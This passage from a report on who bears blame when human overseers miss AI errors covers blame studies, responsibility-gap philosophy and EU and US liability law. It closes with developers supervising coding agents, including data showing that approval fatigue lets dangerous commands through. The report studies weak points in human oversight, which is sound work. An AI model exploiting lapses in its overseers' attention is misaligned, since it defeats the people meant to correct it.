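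Avery's second study is closer to Dana's job, because the machine gives advice and a person makes the decision. A court's adviser recommended bail of $40,000 for a Black defendant instead of the more usual $5,000, and the judge followed the recommendation. The defendant couldn't pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. Auditors later suspected racial bias. Half of the 130 participants were told that the adviser was an AI, and the other half that it was a human expert.

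| Situation | Average fault (0 = the person in charge, 100 = the alternative) |
|---|---|
| Driver or AI, after a crash | 12.5 |
| Driver or the AI's developers | 12.5 |
| Driver or the company that created the AI | 15.4 |
| Judge or AI adviser | 37.6 |
| Judge or human adviser | 46.8 |
| Judge or AI adviser, in a second sample | 38.3 |
| The same, after an explanation of handoff problems | 49.4 |

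Participants assigned more of the fault to the judge when the advice came from an AI. Avery suggests that people hesitate to blame something they consider incapable of moral judgement. On a 100-point scale of moral capacity, participants rated the judge at 63, the human expert at 50 and the AI at 18, and they tended to assign more fault to those they rated higher. The correlation was weak, though, and doesn't prove that one caused the other.

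The last comparison is more encouraging for overseers. When 40 participants read that handoffs set the recipient up for failure, they divided the fault almost evenly between judge and AI. This suggests that Dana's chances depend partly on whether a jury hears about automation bias and the six-second target or sees only her log. The explanation was deliberately one-sided, so the result doesn't show that an even division is correct.

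These participants spent a few minutes on written summaries, without lawyers or deliberation, and used a scale on which giving one side more fault meant giving the other less. In the Key Largo trial, the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla, which would be 33 on Avery's scale. That is one verdict on different facts, but it shows that a jury can give a company a much larger share than Avery's crash participants did.

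### Whether overseers blame themselves

An overseer's own sense of responsibility also matters, because someone who accepts the blame is less likely to contest it. *Don't blame me* describes an experiment in which 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. They watched ten 40-second videos of critical situations and had up to seven seconds after each to choose an action. An AI greyed out any of the six possible actions it classed as unsafe, so some participants could choose from all six and others from four, two or one. In the final video every action led to a crash, so every participant had at least one failure to reflect on.

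Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. The researchers found no difference among those three groups. Accuracy improved only when one action was left. Participants' ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't detectably change. Their ratings of the AI's responsibility did differ between the groups with one and six actions, although the paper's abstract reports no change.

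A deployer could therefore take away most of an overseer's options without making her feel any less responsible. The researchers warn against "pseudo-choices", which look like options but can't prevent the harm. The participants could always reject every action, for example, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because it would not have saved the drone. Dana has two keys, so she may well feel responsible for the fire, even if she had little chance of choosing the right one in six seconds.

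The experiment used a simulated crash, and its participants had no jobs at risk. Scoring might also have the opposite effect if, as Thiel and colleagues suggest, surveillance makes people feel less responsible. An overseer could then feel less responsible while her employer collects more evidence against her.

### When people blame the company

Workers sometimes place blame much higher up. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 514 American workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. TRADESAFE, which sells workplace safety equipment, ran the survey. It included an experiment in which respondents read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake. Each was randomly told that a person had written it, that an AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or that an AI had drafted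 it and no one had reviewed it.

| Version of the procedure | Blamed company leadership or the safety department |
|---|---|
| AI draft, no review | 56% |
| Written by a person | 49% |
| AI draft, reviewed | 39% |

When the unreviewed draft led to a serious injury, only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. This is the best evidence here that people don't always blame the nearest worker.

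It's weaker than it looks, however, because the 56% consists of 28% for leadership and 28% for the safety department. Checking procedures is part of a safety department's job, so some of those respondents were blaming the people who should have been the overseers. The combined share also dropped by 17 percentage points when someone had reviewed the draft. If the three groups were equal in size, chance would be unlikely to explain that drop, though it could explain the 7-point difference between the unreviewed draft and the human-written one. The published figures don't show who received the blame instead. The reviewer is an obvious candidate, and if respondents did blame the reviewer, a company could protect its leaders by adding one, even one who has no time to read the draft.

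The results may also differ from Avery's because respondents had different choices. Avery made people choose between the driver and one alternative, while TRADESAFE's respondents could name leaders, the safety department or an employee. Many people may see management as responsible when it is one of the options.

Other survey answers show how hard it could be to establish what happened. Company leaders were much more likely to say that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents (74%) than frontline workers (36%) or safety professionals (23%). After an accident, a leader could sincerely describe a check that the people supposed to perform it had never seen. Only 18% of workers said that their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content, and 20% had witnessed an adverse outcome linked to such errors, according to Occupational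 Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026). TRADESAFE has a commercial interest in making safety failures look urgent, but no obvious reason to favour one target of blame over another.

HTI (2025), an Australian research institute, tells companies that consumers harmed by an AI system are most likely to hold the deployer's directors, executives and managers responsible. EHS Today's *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?* argues that AI can help employers prepare safety procedures and training but can't be accountable for that work. Workers surveyed by the software company Asana agreed less about who is to blame when AI agents fail, with 20% blaming the end user and 18% blaming IT teams, Startups Magazine reports.

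People probably find it easiest to blame a company when no one checked the AI's work. Once someone has approved it, people can blame that person instead, and a log of the approval makes that blame more convincing.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

So far the question has been whom people blame. Some philosophers argue that for certain AI failures there is nobody it would be fair to blame. The best-known version comes from Andreas Matthias (2004) in *The responsibility gap*, and goes roughly as follows:

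1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine fixes its behaviour in advance. If it fails in normal use, the maker answers for it, and if someone misuses it, the operator does.
3. A learning machine can change the rules it follows while it is in use.
4. So neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict or control what it will do.
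5. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible for some of its actions. Society must stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

The depot's owner could accept most of this and still be responsible for the fire. The fourth step is true of individual decisions, since nobody could have predicted that the AI would mislabel this parcel. But a factory owner who removes the guard from a saw is responsible for the injuries it causes, even without knowing who will be hurt, and the company could have known how often wrong labels get past the check. If the AI gets 5% of labels wrong and a six-second check catches 45% of those, then about 115 wrong labels get past Dana in a shift of 4,200 parcels. A week's audit would have revealed the approximate number.

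The company also chose the six-second target. A manager picked it and could have changed it at any time, whatever the AI may have learned since its installation. Matthias's argument concerns the machine's behaviour, so it does not excuse that decision.

His argument is stronger if the AI retrains itself on Dana's answers. Every wrong label she confirms would then train it to repeat the mistake, and last spring's audit might no longer be accurate. Even so, the company decided to let it keep learning without testing it again. The most convincing gap in responsibility would involve a new type of battery that fails in a way no expert had foreseen. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame then, but the same could happen in a depot that used no AI.

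In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four gaps, which are present at the depot to very different degrees.

A **culpability gap** exists when harm occurs and nobody meets the conditions for blame. The gap is small at the depot, for the reasons above.

A **moral accountability gap** exists when the people involved can't understand or explain their own conduct or the system's. This gap exists in Dana's case because she can't say why the AI chose "clear" and may not remember one parcel out of thousands. Her managers may not understand the label any better, but they can explain the pace and the scoring rule, so the gap excuses them from only some of the questions.

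A **public accountability gap** exists when citizens can't get an explanation for a public institution's decisions. The term applies less to a private depot than to naviHealth, which helped manage benefits under a federal programme. Patients had to sue to find out how an algorithm had influenced decisions about their care.

An **active responsibility gap** exists when, before any harm occurs, the people who design and use a system are not aware enough of their duty to prevent it, or lack the ability or motivation to do so. The depot has an extreme form of this gap because, under the agreement score, no one gains anything by looking for missed batteries. But the deployer created this incentive, so it can hardly defend itself by pointing out that nobody was motivated to look.

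Other philosophers reply that designers and managers remain responsible however complicated the machine is. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson argues that a responsibility gap would result from human decisions about how to develop the technology and assign responsibility for it, not from the technology itself. Her argument fits the depot well, since the company could have named a manager to answer for missed batteries when it installed the AI, and if no one has that duty, it is because the company didn't assign it.

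In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Sven Nyholm (2018) compares automated systems to subordinates who act under someone's supervision. He would find the responsible person by asking who supervises the system and who can stop or update it. At the depot, the company can update the AI and decides how long Dana may look. Dana supervises the AI only in name, but she can stop a parcel, so a careless reading of the test would make her responsible. Nyholm's test works better if it is applied to both the AI and the person watching it.

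The usual objection to all such replies is the problem of many hands. Perhaps neither the developer nor any single manager knew enough to foresee the fire, and that may well reduce the blame each of them deserves. It is a poor defence for the company, which could have combined what its managers knew and asked the developer how the AI performed on damaged batteries. It is harder to say who should have combined the information in content moderation, where a platform may choose the AI and a contractor may set the quota.

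When one deployer chose both the AI and the overseer's targets, someone is nearly always responsible for a failure. There may still be an accountability gap, because someone can be responsible for a failure without having to answer for it.

### Who could have prevented it, and who paid

The main cases differ in how far those with the power to prevent a failure had to bear its consequences.

| Case | Who could have prevented the failure | Whose conduct was recorded | Who bore consequences |
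|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash | The operator; Uber | The operator, in great detail; the car's software | The operator got probation; Uber settled with relatives and lost permission to test in Arizona |
| Key Largo crash | The driver; Tesla | The driver and the car | The jury put 67% of responsibility on the driver and 33% on Tesla, which is appealing |
| naviHealth's length-of-stay target | Case managers; physicians; the company | Case managers, against the algorithm's prediction | Patients paid for care; one manager says the target contributed to her firing; the lawsuit continues |
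| Uber's fraud suspensions | Reviewers; Uber | Drivers; little is public about the reviewers | Drivers lost their accounts; a court later imposed penalties on Uber |
| Errors in Amazon's video review | Reviewers; Amazon | Reviewers' speed, accuracy and inactivity | Reviewers risk retraining or dismissal |
| Meta's wrongful removals in late 2025 | Meta, which traced the increase to a bug | Moderators, though they hadn't caused it | Users lost posts |

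Companies suffered serious consequences mainly where a court or public agency became involved, and those cases are also the most likely to become public. If a company investigates a failure itself, then blames and dismisses a checker, outsiders may never hear of it. The table therefore probably overstates how exposed deployers usually are.

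## Who must answer under the law

A court or regulator can make a company explain its decisions, but only if the company owed someone a duty and there is evidence that it breached that duty. Most of the relevant laws were written for a single layer. Some protect the public from an AI system's mistakes, and others protect workers from the software that manages them. Few rules mention overseers like Dana, who work between the two.

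### Employers' liability for overseers

The worker burned in the depot fire would probably sue the company rather than Dana, because the company has insurance. Common-law countries allow two kinds of claim. In the first, the company is vicariously liable for Dana's negligence. In the second, the company itself was negligent, for instance in setting an unsafe pace. (If the company also employed the burned worker, American workers' compensation law would usually pay set benefits without asking about fault, and bar both claims.)

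The first claim gives the burned worker's lawyer a reason to blame Dana and use her log as evidence. But if she did as well as anyone could at the required pace, she wasn't negligent and the company isn't vicariously liable, so the lawyer has to challenge the pace target instead.

A test from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, an American case of 1947 about a barge, gives an idea of what that would take. Judge Learned Hand considered it negligent to omit a precaution if

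*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the size of the loss. In the depot's invented numbers, giving Dana thirteen seconds instead of six costs about eight and a half minutes of her time for each extra wrong label she catches. That is €2.80 if she costs the company €20 an hour. If one in a hundred of those labels belongs to a damaged battery, keeping one such battery off the aircraft costs €280.

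If one damaged battery in 1,000 starts a fire that does €1 million of damage, the expected loss is €1,000 per damaged battery, and the six-second target looks negligent. If only one in 10,000 starts such a fire, the expected loss is €100 and the target is defensible. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, but a claimant needs some similar evidence, and only the company can measure how many wrong labels get past its checkers.

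A company is generally not vicariously liable for an independent contractor. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court ruled that a bank was not liable for alleged sexual assaults by a doctor who examined its job applicants, because he was in business on his own account. A depot that calls Dana a contractor might hope for the same result, but close monitoring weakens its case because courts look at how much control the company has over the work. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers people who work through apps. It requires authorities to decide whether someone is really an employee based on the facts of the work, including the use of automated monitoring.

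A company that pays the victim can still punish the overseer. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason that is not discriminatory or retaliatory. An employer may even be able to recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords held that a lorry driver who had carelessly reversed into his father, a colleague, owed his employer the damages it had paid. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully. German courts make employees pay nothing for slight carelessness, a share for ordinary negligence and usually everything for gross negligence, so the amount owed would depend largely on how a judge classified Dana's four seconds.

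### When a person's involvement counts

Under European data protection law, the outcome often depends on whether a person really made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result, as the Ola drivers could.

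The company owes this duty to the person the decision is about. Nobody has a data protection right in the label "clear" on a parcel, so Article 22 doesn't regulate the depot's AI. But the article could protect Dana if the company ended her contract because of her score.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A token gesture is not enough. The Amsterdam judges who dismissed Uber's reviews as little more than symbolic took a similar view. The financial risk has since become much larger. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

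A depot manager who sees only Dana's two numbers and has never gone against them would have trouble passing this test. A manager who looks at some of her overrides and hears her reasons would probably pass.

Buying the score from another firm may not free the company from legal responsibility. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor that scores overseers might be making automated decisions about them if its customers nearly always follow its scores.

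Dana could also ask for her own data and for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain in an understandable way how it actually used the person's data, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

Article 22 also creates a reason to monitor overseers. Under the 2018 guidelines, companies should record how much people are involved in a decision and at what stage. A company accused of rubber-stamping will want to show how long its reviewers spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the software. Those records could help an excluded driver, but the company can also use them to discipline a slow reviewer. Article 22 doesn't prevent that, as long as a person makes the disciplinary decision.

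*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) describes a broader limit of data protection law: an employer can comply with it and still impose unreasonable targets, unfair schedules or excessive pressure. Article 22 might get Dana a hearing with a manager, but the manager could listen carefully and still apply the six-second target.

### The AI Act's rules on oversight

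The EU's AI Act deals with oversight more directly, but its main duties apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias.

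Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year delayed them until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

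The annex includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour, or helps decide on promotion and dismissal. The Act can therefore apply to the monitoring system even when it doesn't regulate the AI the worker is supposed to check.

| Workplace | Is the overseen AI high-risk? | Is the monitoring system high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel depot | Probably not | Probably not, if it only counts seconds and matches by fixed rules |
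| Review of drivers flagged for fraud | Yes, if AI helps decide whether drivers keep their accounts | Yes, if AI evaluates the reviewers |
| Content moderation | Not on the list | Yes, if AI evaluates the moderators |
| Automated test car | Separate vehicle rules apply | Probably, if an AI camera evaluates the safety driver for the employer |

Both gaps apply to the depot. A program that follows rules written entirely by people may not count as AI under the Act, however much power it has over someone's job. Aloisi and De Stefano also criticise this omission. If the depot bought a model that predicted which checkers would make mistakes, that model would probably be high-risk, although Dana might find it no worse than the stopwatch.

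Where both systems are high-risk, the Act applies to each one separately. For example, if a reviewer decides whether to suspend drivers, her employer must train her and give her the authority to reject a fraud flag. The employer must also assign someone to oversee the AI that scores her. The Act does not specify how many flags she may have to review in an hour, or whether rejecting one may lower her score.

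She could argue that "authority" means little if using it costs her a bonus, and that "support" must include enough time. Both arguments seem sound. A national authority that accepted them could fine the deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). But Article 26 contains no protection against dismissal, so she might not get her job back even if the deployer were fined.

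The Act already bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A camera that claims to detect whether a moderator is bored would probably be illegal. The ban does not cover a camera that detects a tired driver, because the Act's preamble says physical states such as fatigue are not emotions.

### The overseers whom EU law protects from dismissal

Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires digital labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, to have enough staff to oversee the automated systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them. These overseers must have "the competence, training and authority necessary", including the authority to override a decision. They must also have protection from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment "where they exercise their functions".

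This protection covers the platform's overseers, who check systems that affect drivers and couriers. Uber's fraud reviewers in Kraków are the obvious candidates. Dana doesn't qualify, because her AI assesses parcels. The protection generally doesn't cover content moderators, safety drivers or Amazon's video reviewers either, because the systems they oversee don't manage platform workers.

Article 10's job protection may not cover even the fraud reviewers. The article describes people who oversee and evaluate the effects of automated decisions. A separate paragraph says that a human being must take any decision to suspend or terminate an account, but it does not mention job protection for that person. A platform could argue that its front-line reviewers only take decisions, while a small team at headquarters does the overseeing. A good reply is that the text refers to overriding automated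 decisions, which a reviewer does when she rejects a fraud flag. Reviewers at an outsourcing firm may face a further objection, since the text refers to people whom "the digital labour platform" has charged with oversight.

Suppose a platform allows three minutes per flag. A reviewer takes six because she phones the drivers, and the platform dismisses her for taking too long. It will say that it would have dismissed an equally slow reviewer who confirmed every flag. She can answer that phoning drivers is part of exercising her function, and that a three-minute limit shows the platform doesn't have enough staff for effective oversight. The wording allows her argument, but she would have a stronger case if the platform had scored her on agreement with the software, because then each override would have counted against her directly.

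The reviewer's main difficulty would be proving why she was dismissed. When a courier presents facts suggesting that a platform dismissed them for using their rights under the Directive, the platform must prove that it had another reason. That rule covers people who perform platform work, but not the platform's overseers. But a court hearing a claim under the Directive must be able to order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, so she might obtain the handling times and override rates of colleagues who kept their jobs.

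The drivers get more definite rights. They can demand an explanation of a decision, written reasons for a suspension, and a review that the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated their rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Regulators can fine platforms that breach these rules or Article 10 up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

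Member states had to write all this into national law by December 2, 2026. Stawiska (2026) reported in EUobserver, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, that all but four missed it. Haász (2026), citing EUobserver's survey, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had listed only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia. Haász adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the Directive, and that about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

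In a country that is late in putting the Directive into national law, a reviewer generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company. The EU's Court of Justice can fine the government, as it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a late whistleblower law, but the money does not go to the people who lacked protection.

### The planned Quality Jobs Act

Most monitored overseers work for ordinary employers. The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could extend some of these rules to them. On December 1, 2026, unions including the construction workers' federation EFBWW demonstrated in Brussels ahead of the act's release. Aloisi and De Stefano write that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president, hoped for its adoption in early December.

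There is therefore no official text to apply to Dana. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) says the Act aims to make automated decisions more transparent and human-centred and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. In August, Angene's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026) noted that the Commission had not said whether it would propose one directive or several measures. If the Commission adopts a proposal, Parliament and the member states' governments will still have to agree on a law.

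The European Parliament had already asked for rules on algorithmic management. Parliament's main demand, according to ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems*, was human oversight of every decision that such systems make or support. That would give Dana a person to appeal to, but it would also create a new group of overseers, whose employers could put them under the same time pressure she faces.

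Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess a system's risks to health and autonomy before installing it, suspend it if it proves harmful, and remain responsible for software they buy from others. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a policy brief from Oxford, proposes annual impact assessments and a complete ban on automated termination. For overseers, the assessments may matter more than the ban, because a company that had to measure how a six-second target affects checking would find it hard to claim after a fire that it did not know the effect.

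### Defective software

A person injured by a faulty AI system may also have a claim against its maker. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, and it expressly includes software. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It excludes property used only for business, so a depot could not claim for damage to its loading bay, though a burned worker could claim for the burns.

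The rules on evidence partly make up for the maker knowing more than the worker. Once the worker has presented a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose the evidence it has. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if it appears likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

An overseer's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. If a defective AI labels the battery "clear" and Dana confirms the label, the maker must compensate the worker in full, though national law may let it recover part of the money from others. This removes one reason to blame Dana, at least in the victim's lawsuit. The maker may still argue that its AI was safe enough when used with a careful checker. But courts must consider a product's foreseeable use, and a maker that sells labelling software to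 parcel companies can foresee that some checks will be hurried.

This law is weak on layered oversight because it covers products. The six-second target is a management decision, so strict liability doesn't apply to it unless the company is also the maker. An AI system the depot installed in 2025 also stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

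The proposed directive would have helped Dana's victim less than one might expect, because its preamble excluded cases in which an AI only gave advice and a person made the decision. The stated reason was that such harm is no harder to trace than harm without AI. Because Dana's key press came between the label and the aircraft, the depot could have argued that the directive didn't apply. The preamble's reasoning leaves out how much a target can influence the person's decision.

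### American laws that add a person

No federal statute gives American workers a general right like the one in Article 22. State legislators who worry about automated decisions often require a person to take part. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticise laws that do this without specifying the person's role. They distinguish nine roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, slowing a process down and taking responsibility when it goes wrong.

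A person who corrects errors needs time, information and the power to override the system, while a person who only takes responsibility needs to do little more than sign off, and may become a moral crumple zone. Crootof and her colleagues also warn against assuming that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both, because the combination can fail in ways that neither would alone.

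California's law on health insurance denials defines the role better than most. Since 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, so an algorithm cannot make that decision. The reviewer must also consider the patient's history and circumstances. But the law sets no minimum time per case, and it does not stop an insurer from giving the staff below the physician a target like naviHealth's.

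California's privacy regulator has written a similar definition for employment. From January 1, 2027, larger businesses that let software replace human judgement in decisions such as dismissal or pay must notify workers and explain the system's role on request. A business avoids these duties if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who approves a list of low scorers without reading it would not meet this definition, but the definition doesn't prevent the business from timing that manager.

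California's SB 7, a stricter bill, would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. If they relied on it primarily, a human reviewer would have had to gather other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would burden even businesses that use harmless tools.

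Other laws focus on discrimination. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI in these decisions. An older moderator whose speed score fell because of failing eyesight might have a claim under this law, but an unreasonable target alone would not be enough. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

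New York City's experience suggests that employers will take advantage of a loosely defined human role. The city requires bias audits of software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring and promotion, but employers largely decide for themselves whether their software does. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such software, but outsiders could not tell.

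These laws complement the warehouse quota laws, which at least make employers disclose the required pace. None of them gives overseers the protection for doing their checks properly that Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive is meant to provide.

### A moderator in Italy

Suppose the moderator who left up the post calling for a minority to be driven out worked in Italy for a contractor. It had warned her twice for taking 50 seconds per post when the target was 41. She sped up and missed the new slur, and the contractor dismissed her after a crowd attacked a shop.

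The shopkeeper would struggle to recover anything from her or the contractor, because courts are reluctant to make people pay for crimes that strangers commit. The shopkeeper would have a better chance against the platform, since the user's report may have removed the protection that the Digital Services Act gives hosts who don't know about illegal content, but would still have to show that leaving the post up caused the attack. Product liability is unlikely to help with damage to business property.

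The moderator's dispute is with the contractor. Italy has implemented the Platform Work Directive, but the AI she oversees judges posts rather than workers, so she isn't one of the overseers protected by Article 10. She might try to claim rights as a platform worker instead. The Directive defines a digital labour platform as a service that is provided at least partly at a distance by electronic means, responds to a customer's request, organises paid work, and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. Read literally, that could describe a moderation contractor. But legislators were plainly thinking of apps for drivers and freelancers, so a court may well reject the argument.

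The GDPR is more useful. It lets her request her handling times and audit results, and Article 22 applies if a manager simply approved what the software recommended. From December 2027, if the contractor uses AI to evaluate her, she will also be able to ask the contractor to explain the AI's part in a decision to dismiss her.

Her best protection may be a much older rule of Italian law, which requires the employer to prove that a dismissal was justified. She could point to the two warnings and argue that the contractor had told her to check faster. That would put the target before a judge more directly than any of the newer laws would.

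### A safety driver

A safety driver's position is worse because someone may have died. Suppose an employee is testing an automated car when it hits and kills a cyclist, and the camera recorded her looking down for four seconds. The cyclist's family can sue her employer, which is vicariously liable if she was negligent at work. They can also claim that the employer was itself negligent in leaving one tired person to watch the road. A civil court can divide responsibility, as the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* did between a driver and a carmaker.

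Criminal responsibility does not pass to the employer in this way. Prosecutors can charge the driver for her own conduct even if the company pays all the compensation. As in Tempe, there will probably be much fuller records of her conduct than of the company's.

The AI Act's oversight articles would not require the company to make the car easier to supervise, because automated vehicles come under separate rules. The camera could be high-risk AI if the employer uses it to evaluate her, and the company would then eventually have to appoint a competent person to oversee its output. That person might save her job if the camera had flagged her for looking down at a work tablet. The strict product liability rules may not help the family. A maker can avoid liability by proving that it had not yet put the car on the market or into service, and whether a test car is in service is open to argument.

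Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a human role much more clearly. When an authorised self-driving car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for most offences that arise from how the car drives. A company must answer to regulators for the driving instead. The immunity ends once the car has signalled the person to take over and enough time has passed for them to do so. The British government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

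The immunity applies only after the authorities have approved a car as able to drive itself safely. A safety driver in a prototype has no such protection, because her job is to supervise a car that has not yet been approved.

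## Designing oversight in which AI also watches the overseers

Many software developers now supervise AI agents, programs that plan a task, then edit files and run commands to carry it out. Like safety drivers, these developers let a machine do the work and step in when it goes wrong, but they can usually also rewrite the agent's instructions or reject its plan before it starts. Their working habits are unusually well documented because the agent's maker can record every approval.

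### Developers and their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the same company as the researchers, partly because developers elsewhere were wary of discussing confidential projects. A sample like this can show what forms oversight takes, but not how common each one is. Agents have also improved a great deal since the interviews.

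Developers did some of their oversight before the agent started. They listed files it must never delete, drafted a plan with it, or split the task into small pieces that they could test separately. Few watched the agent while it worked. Most of the oversight developers described was reviewing the finished code, for which they relied on four shortcuts.

| Shortcut | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Judging the work by the agent's plan | Steps that departed from the plan |
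| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Skimming summaries, file lists and explanations | Small errors in a long output |
| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory | Errors that only an expert would recognise |

One interviewee released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since agents produce more than anyone can study closely. That seems fair, but the shortcuts can still let errors through.

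Anthropic has measured some of these habits in users of its coding agent, Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to run a command, but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

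Experienced users are less likely to approve each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving everything to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but not every interruption is a correction. In 17% of interruptions, users stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

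Managing other agents is still a small part of what people do with Claude Code directly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In 5% of them, the main purpose was either testing code or orchestrating agents or automated pipelines, so orchestration alone accounts for less. The figure leaves out sessions that other programs start, where much of the orchestration probably happens. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

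*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. An employee who did nothing but watch could therefore spend only ten minutes on each hour of an agent's work. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read what their agents write. Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes building tools to make the agents' work visible and monitoring the pipelines the agents run in.

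In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that 80% of the delays in these sessions come from agents waiting for a person. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) objects that the company's report does not address whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The question also matters for safety. A company that regards a waiting agent as waste has a reason to hurry the person the agent is waiting for, which would put that person under the same pressure as Dana.

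### Tracking, pay and power

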